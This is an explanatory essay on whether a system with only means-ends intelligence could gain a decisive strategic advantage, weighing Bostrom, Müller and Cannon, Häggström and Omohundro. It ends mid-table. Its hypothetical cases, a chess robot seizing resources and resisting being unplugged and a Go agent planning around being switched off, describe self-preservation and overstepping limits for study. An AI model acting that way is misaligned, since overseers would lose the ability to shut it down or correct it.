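# Means-Ends Intelligence and General Intelligence: Could a System That Only Predicts and Plans Gain a Decisive Strategic Advantage?

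## What is means-ends intelligence, and what does general intelligence add to it?

Means-ends intelligence is skill at predicting, planning, and choosing means to a given end. An agent can have a great deal of it without ever asking whether the end is worth pursuing. It is central to a well-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) laid out the argument's main premises, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed them at length. Bostrom argues that a machine with enough of this skill, pursuing a goal that takes no account of humans, might become powerful enough to dominate the world. Critics reply that gaining such power would require a richer kind of intelligence, which would also let the machine examine its own goals and perhaps give up the dangerous ones. Much of the disagreement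 is about what "intelligence" means.

### Unreasonable without being unintelligent

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chooses this definition because he wants to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and skill at getting results is the most relevant thing to know about them for that purpose. He treats whether their conduct would be prudent or morally justifiable as a separate question, and warns that it should not distract anyone from systems that fail such tests but still strongly influence the world.

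Philosophers often expect more than this of a rational agent. To distinguish intelligence from rationality, Bostrom borrows a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, and he has no strange belief about Tuesdays that would explain this. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and needs only the point that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he may forecast and plan perfectly well.

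The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty shows where the oddity lies. An agent that follows it lists the possible outcomes of each action, gives each outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome (the utility), multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is an outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent takes $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$.

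Suppose that Parfit's man needs an operation and can book it for Tuesday or Wednesday. On Tuesday the hospital has no anaesthetic, and he faces even odds of 100 or 60 units of pain. On Wednesday it has some, with a 90% chance of 5 units and a 10% chance that the drug fails and he suffers 60. For an ordinary patient, whose utility is simply the pain with a minus sign, the sums are:

- Tuesday: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−60) = −80
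- Wednesday: 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−60) = −10.5

The ordinary patient books Wednesday. Parfit's man accepts the same probabilities, but any pain on a Tuesday has a utility of zero for him, so he compares 0 with −10.5 and books Tuesday. His forecasts and arithmetic are sound. If he has made a mistake, it is in his utilities, which the rule does not test.

If the man wanted the least pain over his whole life, the Tuesday booking would be a mistake about means, and so a failure of intelligence in Bostrom's sense too. Parfit rules this out by stipulating that the man simply doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

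### The same idea as a measure

This conception predates Bostrom. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added probabilities, in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, and in the twentieth John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory axioms. One axiom is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. AI researchers adopted the idea for machines. People define the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. In Russell's statement of their view, a machine is intelligent "to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve ...".

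The words "can be expected to" matter because this kind of intelligence raises an agent's chance of success given what it knows, but no amount of it guarantees success. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, not knowing that a yes in round thirteen will make the questioner draw a gun and shoot. A player too dim to have spotted the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice, even though it led to a worse outcome.

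*Superintelligence* drew the complaint, in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. Legg and Hutter had tried to do so. They started from dozens of informal definitions and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version scores an agent as follows:

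$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols stand for the following.

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as nothing more than a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a matching rule that assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe next and to how much reward it will receive.
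- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the value that the agent achieves in the environment: the total reward that $\pi$ can expect to collect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

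The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. Nobody thinks 58 is the intelligent answer, and the weighting favours agents that learn as most people do.

Suppose the sum covers only two environments, a simple one with complexity 2, and so weight 1/4, and a complicated one with complexity 5, and so weight 1/32. A specialist that collects the full reward of 1 in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.03. A generalist that collects half the reward in each scores about 0.14. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed,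 Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. On their measure, Deep Blue ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation, because that learner can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

The measure is unusable as a practical test because no program can compute $K$. It also depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a program's length varies with the machine. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) repeats the objection that for any software agent, some reference machine makes it optimal by this measure. Legg and Hutter had already argued that switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. That is true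 of complexities, but the weights are powers of two, so a 30-bit shift changes a weight by a factor of about a billion. The formula is therefore better taken as an exact statement of an idea than as a scale for ranking actual systems.

Legg and Hutter's formal measure treats intelligence as breadth, the ability to earn reward in many different environments. The agent's formal goal is always to collect reward, but each environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. An agent earns no credit under this measure for asking whether the reward is worth having.

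### From predictor to goal-reflecting agent

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) identifies AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, as the highest scorer on this scale. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes AIXI as a combination of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, and the expected-utility rule, which uses the predictions to choose actions. Without the rule, AIXI would still predict very well but would do nothing with its predictions. Prediction can therefore be separated from the pursuit of goals, at least in theory, and the ability to judge goals is a further addition to both.

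A predictor is a system built or trained to make accurate forecasts, and it outputs nothing else. When heavy rain is heading for a reservoir above a town, for example, it might report a 30% chance that water will top the dam if the gates stay shut, and a 60% chance that the low streets will flood if the gates open tonight.

A means-ends agent also makes forecasts, and uses them to search for actions that serve a fixed goal, which it does not evaluate. If the goal is to keep as much water as possible, the agent forecasts the result of each available gate setting and picks the one that leaves the most water on average. Flooded streets enter the calculation only if they affect the water level.

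An agent capable of goal reflection can do all this and can also ask whether a full reservoir is worth a flooded town. If it decides it isn't, it can change its goal.

Two of Legg and Hutter's test environments show the difference between forecasting and acting. In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. The guess doesn't affect the coins, so a predictor that reports the most likely outcome does as well as possible. In the other environment, the agent is rewarded only when its action differs from its previous one. Knowing this rule brings no reward unless the agent uses it to choose its actions.

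### Two meanings of "general"

Writers use "general intelligence" to mean two things. The first is domain generality, which is competence across many kinds of task and environment, whatever the goals. Legg and Hutter measure this, and Russell means it when he defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans can. He adds that this breadth does not increase along a single dimension. For example, a search engine has excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program.

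General intelligence also adds goal reflection, the capacity to assess and revise one's own final goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, expect general intelligence to include it. They point out that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop. They use "instrumental intelligence" as their term for means-ends intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals, and argue that the case for AI risk relies on both senses of "intelligence". These critics understand general intelligence as domain generality combined with goal reflection.

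Under these definitions, an agent can have either domain generality or goal reflection without the other. AIXI would have as much domain generality as an agent can have but no goal reflection. Müller and Cannon cite Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, who observe that such a system has no room to revise its reward function. It is also logically possible for a creature with very limited skills to reconsider its aims now and then. Deep Blue has neither capacity, and human beings have a fair amount of both.

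Ethics blurs the line between domain generality and goal reflection, because a system that outperforms people in virtually every domain should also be good at ethical reasoning. But a machine could write excellent moral philosophy as a task, as it might write about chess, without ever applying the conclusions to its own goal. Critics doubt that a very capable system could keep the two separate. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, doubts that there is a second kind of intelligence at all. He can find no aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he counts all of it as instrumental. That dispute is about what actual minds would be like, and the concepts are distinct however it is resolved.

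### What goals have to do with it

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Few people want to file a tax return for its own sake, but almost everyone files one because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. The distinction is essential to the debate because goal reflection concerns final goals, whereas every planner constantly revises its instrumental goals as new information comes in.

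Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and one can picture intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. Bostrom thinks an agent can search for good plans to achieve any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting sand grains, calculating the decimals of pi or making paperclips. He finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but he doesn't rest the thesis on it, since an agent with strong enough standing desires could follow them even if Hume was wrong.

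The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible, not which goals real machines are likely to have, and Bostrom says outright that it does not make any chosen goal easy to install. The thesis is hard to deny under his definition of intelligence, but it is far more contentious if "intelligence" includes goal reflection.

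Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists survival, unchanged final goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi can both use more energy and more computers, and neither will achieve much if someone switches it off. Even an agent with a modest goal could seek a lot of resources. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources after making them so that it could keep checking the count, as long as the checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

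Bostrom qualifies this thesis more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He writes of "many" agents and "a wide range" of situations, and he gives cases where the pattern fails. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. An agent with rivals of similar strength may find that expansion isn't worthwhile. The thesis is strongest for an agent that has open-ended goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

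### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book tentatively defines a superintelligence as any mind whose cognitive performance is far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest". A mind could meet this definition without having armies, money or control of territory.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading-group discussion hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant cited page 78 of Bostrom's book for the definition. That participant and *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) both refer to "technological and other advantages", while *Don't Fear the Reaper* mentions only technological advantage.

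The extra words matter for an example the same participant offered, the Spanish conquests in America, in which Cortés and Pizarro, each with a few hundred men, overthrew large empires. Others answered that imported disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. The example is weak if only technology counts, but much stronger if alliances and luck with disease count too, in which case dominance need not depend on better technology.

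*Scenarios and branch points* also proposes a stricter version, which requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Few historical conquerors would qualify. In every version, the advantage is relative to the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The holder also need not be a machine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the term to a nation that races to build superintelligence to gain such a lead. Since superintelligence is a mental ability and decisive strategic advantage is a position in the world, an argument that one leads to the other has to show how.

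### Two readings of "purely predictive agent"

People sometimes call the kind of machine at issue a "purely predictive agent", which can mean either a predictor or a means-ends agent. A predictor only issues forecasts. The language model GPT-3, which Russell describes as a very large network trained to predict the next word in a sequence, comes close to this. A means-ends agent uses its forecasts to pursue fixed goals, and is "purely" predictive only in the sense that it predicts and plans without ever evaluating those goals. Means-ends agents range from chess programs, which have a tiny domain, to Bostrom's paperclip maker, which has an enormous one.

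His argument for instrumental convergence is about means-ends agents, which have a final goal and act on it. It doesn't apply to a predictor until someone shows that the predictor also has a goal, or that somebody else is acting on its forecasts.

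## Does the case for AI takeover use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon think the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their reading, when Bostrom and others explain why an advanced machine would escape human control, they mean something like human intelligence, but more of it. When they explain why the machine might have a dangerous goal, they mean only skill at choosing means. Logicians call this kind of shift equivocation, and it can make an argument fail even when all its premises are true. For example, feathers are light and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark, because "light" refers first to weight and then to color.

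### The two premises

Müller and Cannon reduce the case for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out, to a short argument:

- Singularity claim: there is a real chance that people will build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

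The "singularity" is the point when, according to some forecasts, machines will overtake people and keep improving themselves. The orthogonality thesis used here is Bostrom's, but it omits his qualifier "more or less". If a machine that nobody can control might have almost any goal, it might have one that leads to human extinction.

The evidence for two senses of "intelligence" comes mostly from Bostrom's wording. For the singularity claim, Müller and Cannon quote his 2014 definition of superintelligence as a mind far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest. Because humans think about which goals are worth having, Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligent machine to be able to do so too. For the orthogonality thesis, they quote his 2012 paper, which roughly equates intelligence with "the capacity for instrumental reasoning".

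To expose the shift, they attach a subscript to each use of the word, *g* for general and *i* for instrumental:

- There is a real chance that people will build superintelligent$_g$ AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- A system can combine any level of intelligence$_i$ with any goal.
- Conclusion: superintelligent$_{g,i}$ AI is an existential risk.

Now the orthogonality thesis is no longer about the machine in the singularity claim. Müller and Cannon go on to ask whether either sense could serve throughout, and set out their answers in a table:

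| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Means-ends intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

The argument works only if some row has "consistent" in both columns, and none does. The question marks are theirs. They doubt that general intelligence could be combined with just any goal, because a generally intelligent machine could think about its goals and change them. They also doubt that means-ends intelligence could threaten humanity's existence, because programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go at a superhuman level without endangering anyone, and they don't see how such a program would come to consider anything outside the game.

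Müller and Cannon also accept that the singularity claim is true of general intelligence and that the orthogonality thesis is true of means-ends intelligence. They grant that a superintelligent means-ends agent is possible, though they suspect that it would need to understand people's intentions and ethical thinking. They warn that very capable means-ends AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake or overlooked a better argument for existential risk. Even so, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats their paper as a rare scholarly critique in a debate where critics have mostly made their case in the media.

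### An earlier version with three senses

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay published online in December 2018, had already made a similar charge against Bostrom's 2014 book. It distinguishes three senses of "intelligence" in the book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a single measurable quantity similar to IQ, and means-ends skill. It then rates how likely four parts of Bostrom's story would be under each sense. One part is that the machine acquires all of what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include strategy, hacking, technological research and manipulating people.

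| Part of the story | Breadth | Single quantity | Means-ends skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change to goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

The whole story isn't rated likely in any column. The essay calls its ratings vague and subjective. The important one for this dispute is "highly unlikely" for a means-ends agent with all the superpowers. The essay's reason is that planning is only one of many human abilities, and that research, language and manipulation take much more than planning.

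But Bostrom refers to means-ends reasoning "in general", and Legg and Hutter's measure is based on success across a vast range of environments. Manipulating someone is a means-ends problem, because the agent has to find the words that will get the person to do what it wants. An agent that is bad at this has a gap in its means-ends intelligence. The low rating therefore depends on treating means-ends skill as a narrow talent.

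### Is the argument invalid?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The version with subscripts is invalid, as Müller and Cannon say. There could be a world in which every generally intelligent machine escapes human control, thinks over its goals, and settles on harmless ones. Means-ends agents in this world can have any goal, including terrible ones, but they never become powerful enough to escape. The singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true there, yet superintelligent AI is no threat to humanity.

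Müller and Cannon argue that the case still uses "intelligence" in two senses even if general intelligence includes means-ends intelligence. The orthogonality thesis would then be true of only one part of general intelligence, while the singularity claim needs the whole. They are right about the logic. A skilled driver, for example, can have contempt for traffic law. A good driving instructor must be a skilled driver, but it doesn't follow that a good instructor can have that contempt, because the job also requires something that the contempt would spoil. In the same way, a harmful goal might be compatible with means-ends intelligence but not survive in a mind that also reflected on its goals.

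It is less clear that Bostrom made this mistake. His 2012 paper describes a superintelligent agent "whose instrumental reasoning capacities far exceed those of any human", which is means-ends intelligence to a much greater degree. Bostrom says an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain, so he doesn't equate superintelligence with means-ends intelligence. But he doesn't require a superintelligent agent to reflect on its goals either. He allows that fully understanding morality might take some faculty that a superb planner lacks.

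The 2014 definition is about domain generality, or breadth of performance. The dispute is over whether goal reflection comes with it. Müller and Cannon's table has no row for means-ends intelligence with wide domain generality, which seems to be what Bostrom has in mind. AlphaZero lacks that generality. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that there may be a continuum between strictly instrumental intelligence and the unlimited consideration of goals, but they doubt that any point on it is broad enough for world domination and still excludes ethical reflection.

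They also take the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence has no connection to the ability to reflect on goals. But Bostrom's wording is about which goals an agent can have, not which questions it can think about. When they invited comments on their paper on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader pointed out that an agent can consider any proposition about ethics without being motivated by it.

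Their two-premise version also leaves out instrumental convergence, which Bostrom combines with the orthogonality thesis to explain why even an agent with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, another reconstruction of his case, lists instrumental convergence separately. It also includes the claim that a superintelligence could take control of all the resources on Earth, and concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

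### One sense for both premises

Häggström replies that the argument needs only means-ends intelligence. He takes Müller and Cannon to be saying that general intelligence includes non-instrumental skills, which get in the way of the agent's goals and so would stop it from, say, turning the world into paperclips. He doubts that such skills exist and proposes to count all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

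Häggström holds that reasoning can be instrumental even when it leads an agent to abandon its final goal. In one of his examples, a more powerful machine orders a paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the paperclip maker obeys, the machine will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal as a means of achieving its original one.

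This shows that an agent can revise its goals by means-ends reasoning, but not that all goal revision works this way. Müller and Cannon could cite their example of a person who was raised to count grains of sand but stops after thinking it over. Häggström could answer that she must have had some other goal all along, such as living a worthwhile life. But if he explains every change of mind by a hidden goal, it is hard to see what could count as the clear counterexample he asks for.

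His proposal removes the ambiguity, since both premises can now use "intelligence" in the same sense, but the worry behind the objection remains. Someone who accepts that all intelligence is instrumental can still ask whether a machine with enough of it to take over the world would also examine its final goal and give it up.

### "Would" and "could"

In Müller and Cannon's wording, the singularity claim is that superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control. A LessWrong reader took this to mean that it definitely would, and objected that few people who worry about AI believe that. The reader thought nearly all of them believe that it *could* escape control, and that a more pessimistic group, including the reader, considers the probability unacceptably high. Müller and Cannon confirmed that they had meant "definitely", but conceded that the argument might not need this, in which case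 it would be structured differently.

The argument may require a less intelligent machine if it claims only that the machine could escape, not that it certainly would. If escape is certain, it is natural to imagine a machine that surpasses humans at everything, since any weakness might let them stop it. But strength in the right areas might be enough to make escape possible, especially if people were unprepared. The weaker claim therefore gives less reason to think that the machine must have every human capacity, including goal reflection.

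### A repaired argument

With "could" in place of "would", the argument needs only one notion of intelligence:

- Power: enough means-ends skill, across enough domains, could bring dominance.
- Compatibility: such skill is compatible with almost any final goal.
- Conflict: some of those goals conflict with human survival.
- Conclusion: a system could dominate the world while pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival.

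The argument needs one clarification to be valid, because two things can each be possible without being possible together. A coin can land heads or tails, for example, but not both on one toss. The power premise has to mean that, in some circumstances that could really arise, any system with enough means-ends skill would gain dominance if dominance served its final goal. The compatibility premise has to apply in those same circumstances.

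The goal of making as many paperclips as possible conflicts with human survival because, as Bostrom notes of such goals, human bodies are physical resources and living humans might be a threat. By the compatibility premise, a system with the required skill could have this goal in the circumstances described. Dominance would serve the goal by giving the system more material and fewer opponents, so by the power premise, the system would gain dominance. The premises therefore imply that a dominant system whose goal conflicts with human survival is possible, and the argument uses "means-ends skill" in the same sense throughout.

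The compatibility premise is weaker than some versions of the orthogonality thesis. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal in any environment. On the weak version, each such combination is possible in at least one environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong version. The repaired argument doesn't need the strong version, but the weak one is not quite enough, because the system might not be able to take over in the environment that allows the combination. The argument needs at least one harmful goal to be compatible with great skill in an environment where that skill brings dominance.

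The conclusion is a possibility with no probability attached. It would be equally true whether half of all such systems had harmful goals or only one in a billion did. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that a modest claim about what is theoretically possible can turn into an exaggerated view of the chance of hostile AI. Häggström points out that a risk is any probability above zero, so he thinks the argument for existential risk can succeed even if one isn't sure that it is sound. He adds that he doesn't mean a tiny probability, and puts existential risk from AI over the next hundred years somewhere near 10%. He bases that estimate on reasons given in a separate book, and the repaired argument would not produce any probability.

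Other arguments claim much more, such as one that Svarc discusses in *Defending Alignment*. Its premises are that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, all within the next few thousand years. This argument does not equivocate on "intelligence", because the word never appears in it. But both premises are about what *will* happen, so each needs evidence that the repaired argument does not need.

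### What the objection must show

The repaired argument does not equivocate, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. The conflict premise is hard to reject. To reject the power premise, the critic must show that dominance requires goal reflection as well as means-ends skill. A defender could then add goal reflection to the description of the dangerous system, so the critic must also show that goal reflection would reliably lead to harmless goals.

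Neither point is enough alone. If dominance requires goal reflection, but reflection often leaves a system's goals unchanged or makes them worse, then any system that took over would have examined its goals and might still kill everyone. If reflection always leads to harmless goals, but a system can take over without it, then reflective systems would be safe and the danger would come from the others. Both points were true in the imaginary world that made the version with subscripts invalid, and the critic needs the real world to resemble that one.

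The critic must therefore show both that a harmful system cannot win power without reflecting on its goals and that it cannot keep its harmful goal once it does reflect. These claims are compatible. A spy may need to know a people well enough to pass as one of them, and may grow too fond of them to betray them. But some spies do betray them, so the critic has to explain why reflection would more reliably lead a machine to give up its harmful goal.

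How reliable reflection must be depends on the claim being disputed. To refute the claim that disaster is possible, reflection would have to make every system harmless. If it made 99 out of every 100 harmless, disaster would still be possible but much less likely, which would be an important result. Reflection would also have to work before a system did anything irreversible.

"Harmless" has to mean harmless to humans, which is not the same as ethical. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction is the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might be persuaded by them, perhaps without harming anyone. So even on their view, better ethical reasoning doesn't guarantee that humanity survives.

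A critic might instead deny that intelligence can be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes this separation. In evolved creatures, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built into it. This is a reason to doubt that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely, at least in minds that evolved, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't build an exception. Built-in values also wouldn't necessarily protect humans, because a machine that cared above all about its own survival might be no safer than the paperclip maker.

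## Can a means-ends agent look beyond the task it was given?

A critic who rejects the power premise can start from Müller and Cannon's observation that superhuman Go programs endanger nobody. More skill at Go doesn't seem likely to change that, because a program that searches only through board moves has no representation of electricity, money or its own off switch, so it can't find a plan that involves them.

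Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. They list thoughts it would have to be capable of for the case for AI risk to work: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it would have a better chance of winning if it dominated the world. To have these thoughts, the program must be able to consider things outside the game, and Müller and Cannon suspect that the same ability would also let it question the goal of winning.

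### The frame problem

A system's frame is the set of facts, options and consequences that it treats as relevant to its task. Müller and Cannon take the word from the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty for programs that reason in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. A program whose only rules are that painting changes colour and moving changes position can't conclude that the object is now blue, because it has no rule that moving leaves colour unchanged. Programmers could write a rule for each non-effect, but 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 rules. Researchers have more or less solved this by having programs assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

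Philosophers took up a harder version of the problem. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon in it, but the room temperature hasn't changed. A robot with millions of beliefs can't check them all every time it moves an arm, so it should check only the relevant ones. Which ones are relevant depends on the job. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard.

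The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because the robot must pick out the relevant features to recognise the context, but it needs a broader context to pick them out, and so on. Jerry Fodor called this Hamlet's problem, that of knowing when to stop thinking. Game-playing programs avoid it because their designers fix in advance everything that could matter. Much of the difficulty comes from an older style of AI, in which programs store beliefs as sentences, though some philosophers argue that neural networks face the problem too.

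The AlphaGo question is fair, and success at a board game is poor evidence that a system could cope with an open-ended world. But the tea example also supports the other side. The clear shelf is relevant only because the robot's job is to clean, so the robot has to use its goal to sort the facts, but it doesn't have to ask whether the cupboard is worth cleaning.

### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon compare means-ends intelligence to a foot soldier, and general intelligence to the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem of fighting and staying alive remains much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. They argue that calling both "just 'problem solving'" misses the difference between optimising within one frame and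 moving between many.

That difference is real, but the general in their story never questions whether to win the war. She gives up the battle to help win the war, so she revises an instrumental goal and keeps the final one. A general who decided that the war was unjust and went home would be engaging in goal reflection, and she might be a worse strategist than a colleague who never considered the question. Their comparison shows that strategy requires changes of frame, but not that it requires assessing final goals.

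The same is true of an adult who lets a young child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. The adult probably never wanted to win for its own sake. Müller and Cannon also mention a player who feels morally obliged to stop because something more important has come up. That is closer to goal reflection, but a player can win at chess without ever having that thought.

They ask why a machine that can realise what is relevant would stop before realising that reflection on its goals is relevant, and they think any such line is arbitrary. The line is principled, though, for a machine that judges relevance by its goal, because a consideration is then relevant only if it changes the forecast of reaching that goal. "I can't win if someone turns me off" changes the forecast of winning at Go, whereas "Some things are more important than winning at Go" does not. Ethics can still be relevant as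 information about people, since a machine planning a bribe would need to predict whether the opponent would find it dishonourable. Whether engineers would actually produce a very capable machine that judges relevance only in this way is a further question.

### Omohundro's chess computer

The best-known story of a machine looking beyond its given task comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), who argues that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. In Müller and Cannon's retelling, a computer has the goal of maximising its chess performance. After much self-improvement, it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help. It might then study its opponents' psychology, and conclude that the safest course is to take all the energy for itself or to kill everyone.

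The reasoning here is instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls the resulting subgoals "drives" because they appear in so many kinds of systems. PsyPost's *Autonomous machines* quotes his answer to roboticists who say they can always unplug the machine: from a chess robot's point of view, a future in which it is unplugged is one in which it wins no games.

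Müller and Cannon object that the computer becomes dangerous only because it can step outside the frame of chess moves, an ability they regard as a mark of general intelligence. They have found a gap in Omohundro's argument, which explains why a chess machine would use money or electricity once it understood their uses, but not how it would come to understand them. Omohundro says the robot will go after money if it learns about money and what money can buy. AlphaZero, Müller and Cannon's counterexample, never learns about money. Both sides could be right, because Omohundro is describing a machine with a broad knowledge of the world, which AlphaZero lacks.

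The wording of the goal also affects whether an agent looks beyond its task. "Maximise chess performance" has no natural end, and almost anything might contribute to it, whereas a program can "pick the best move in this position" by considering only the board.

### What a wider frame requires

A system can consider bribery or its own shutdown only if its world model covers them. A world model is whatever the system uses to forecast what will happen. AlphaZero's covers the rules of its games, whereas a language model trained on a large share of human writing has at least some information about bribes and power cuts. A system broadens its world model by getting better at prediction, which even a predictor with no goals could do.

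The system also needs actions that affect things beyond the board. A program whose only output is a position on a Go board can't bribe anyone, no matter how much it knows about bribery. Its designers could change that by giving it email and a bank account, and it might find uses for them that the designers didn't foresee. None of this involves assessing final goals either.

The last requirement is a judgement of relevance, which involves the goal only as a standard to measure against. For example, suppose a Go-playing agent has a match tomorrow. Its goal assigns a utility of 1 to a recorded win and 0 to everything else, so its expected utility is its chance of a recorded win.

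At first the agent models only the board, and it calculates that it will win with a probability of 0.55. But there is a 20% chance that technicians will switch it off during the match, which would count as a loss, so its true probability of winning is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. The agent's forecast is wrong because its model is too narrow, and that is a failure of means-ends intelligence by any definition.

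Now the agent learns about technicians, rented computers and the human opponent, and it gets email and a bank account. It has time for one extra step before the match.

| Extra step | Chance of staying on | Chance of winning if it stays on | Chance of a recorded win |
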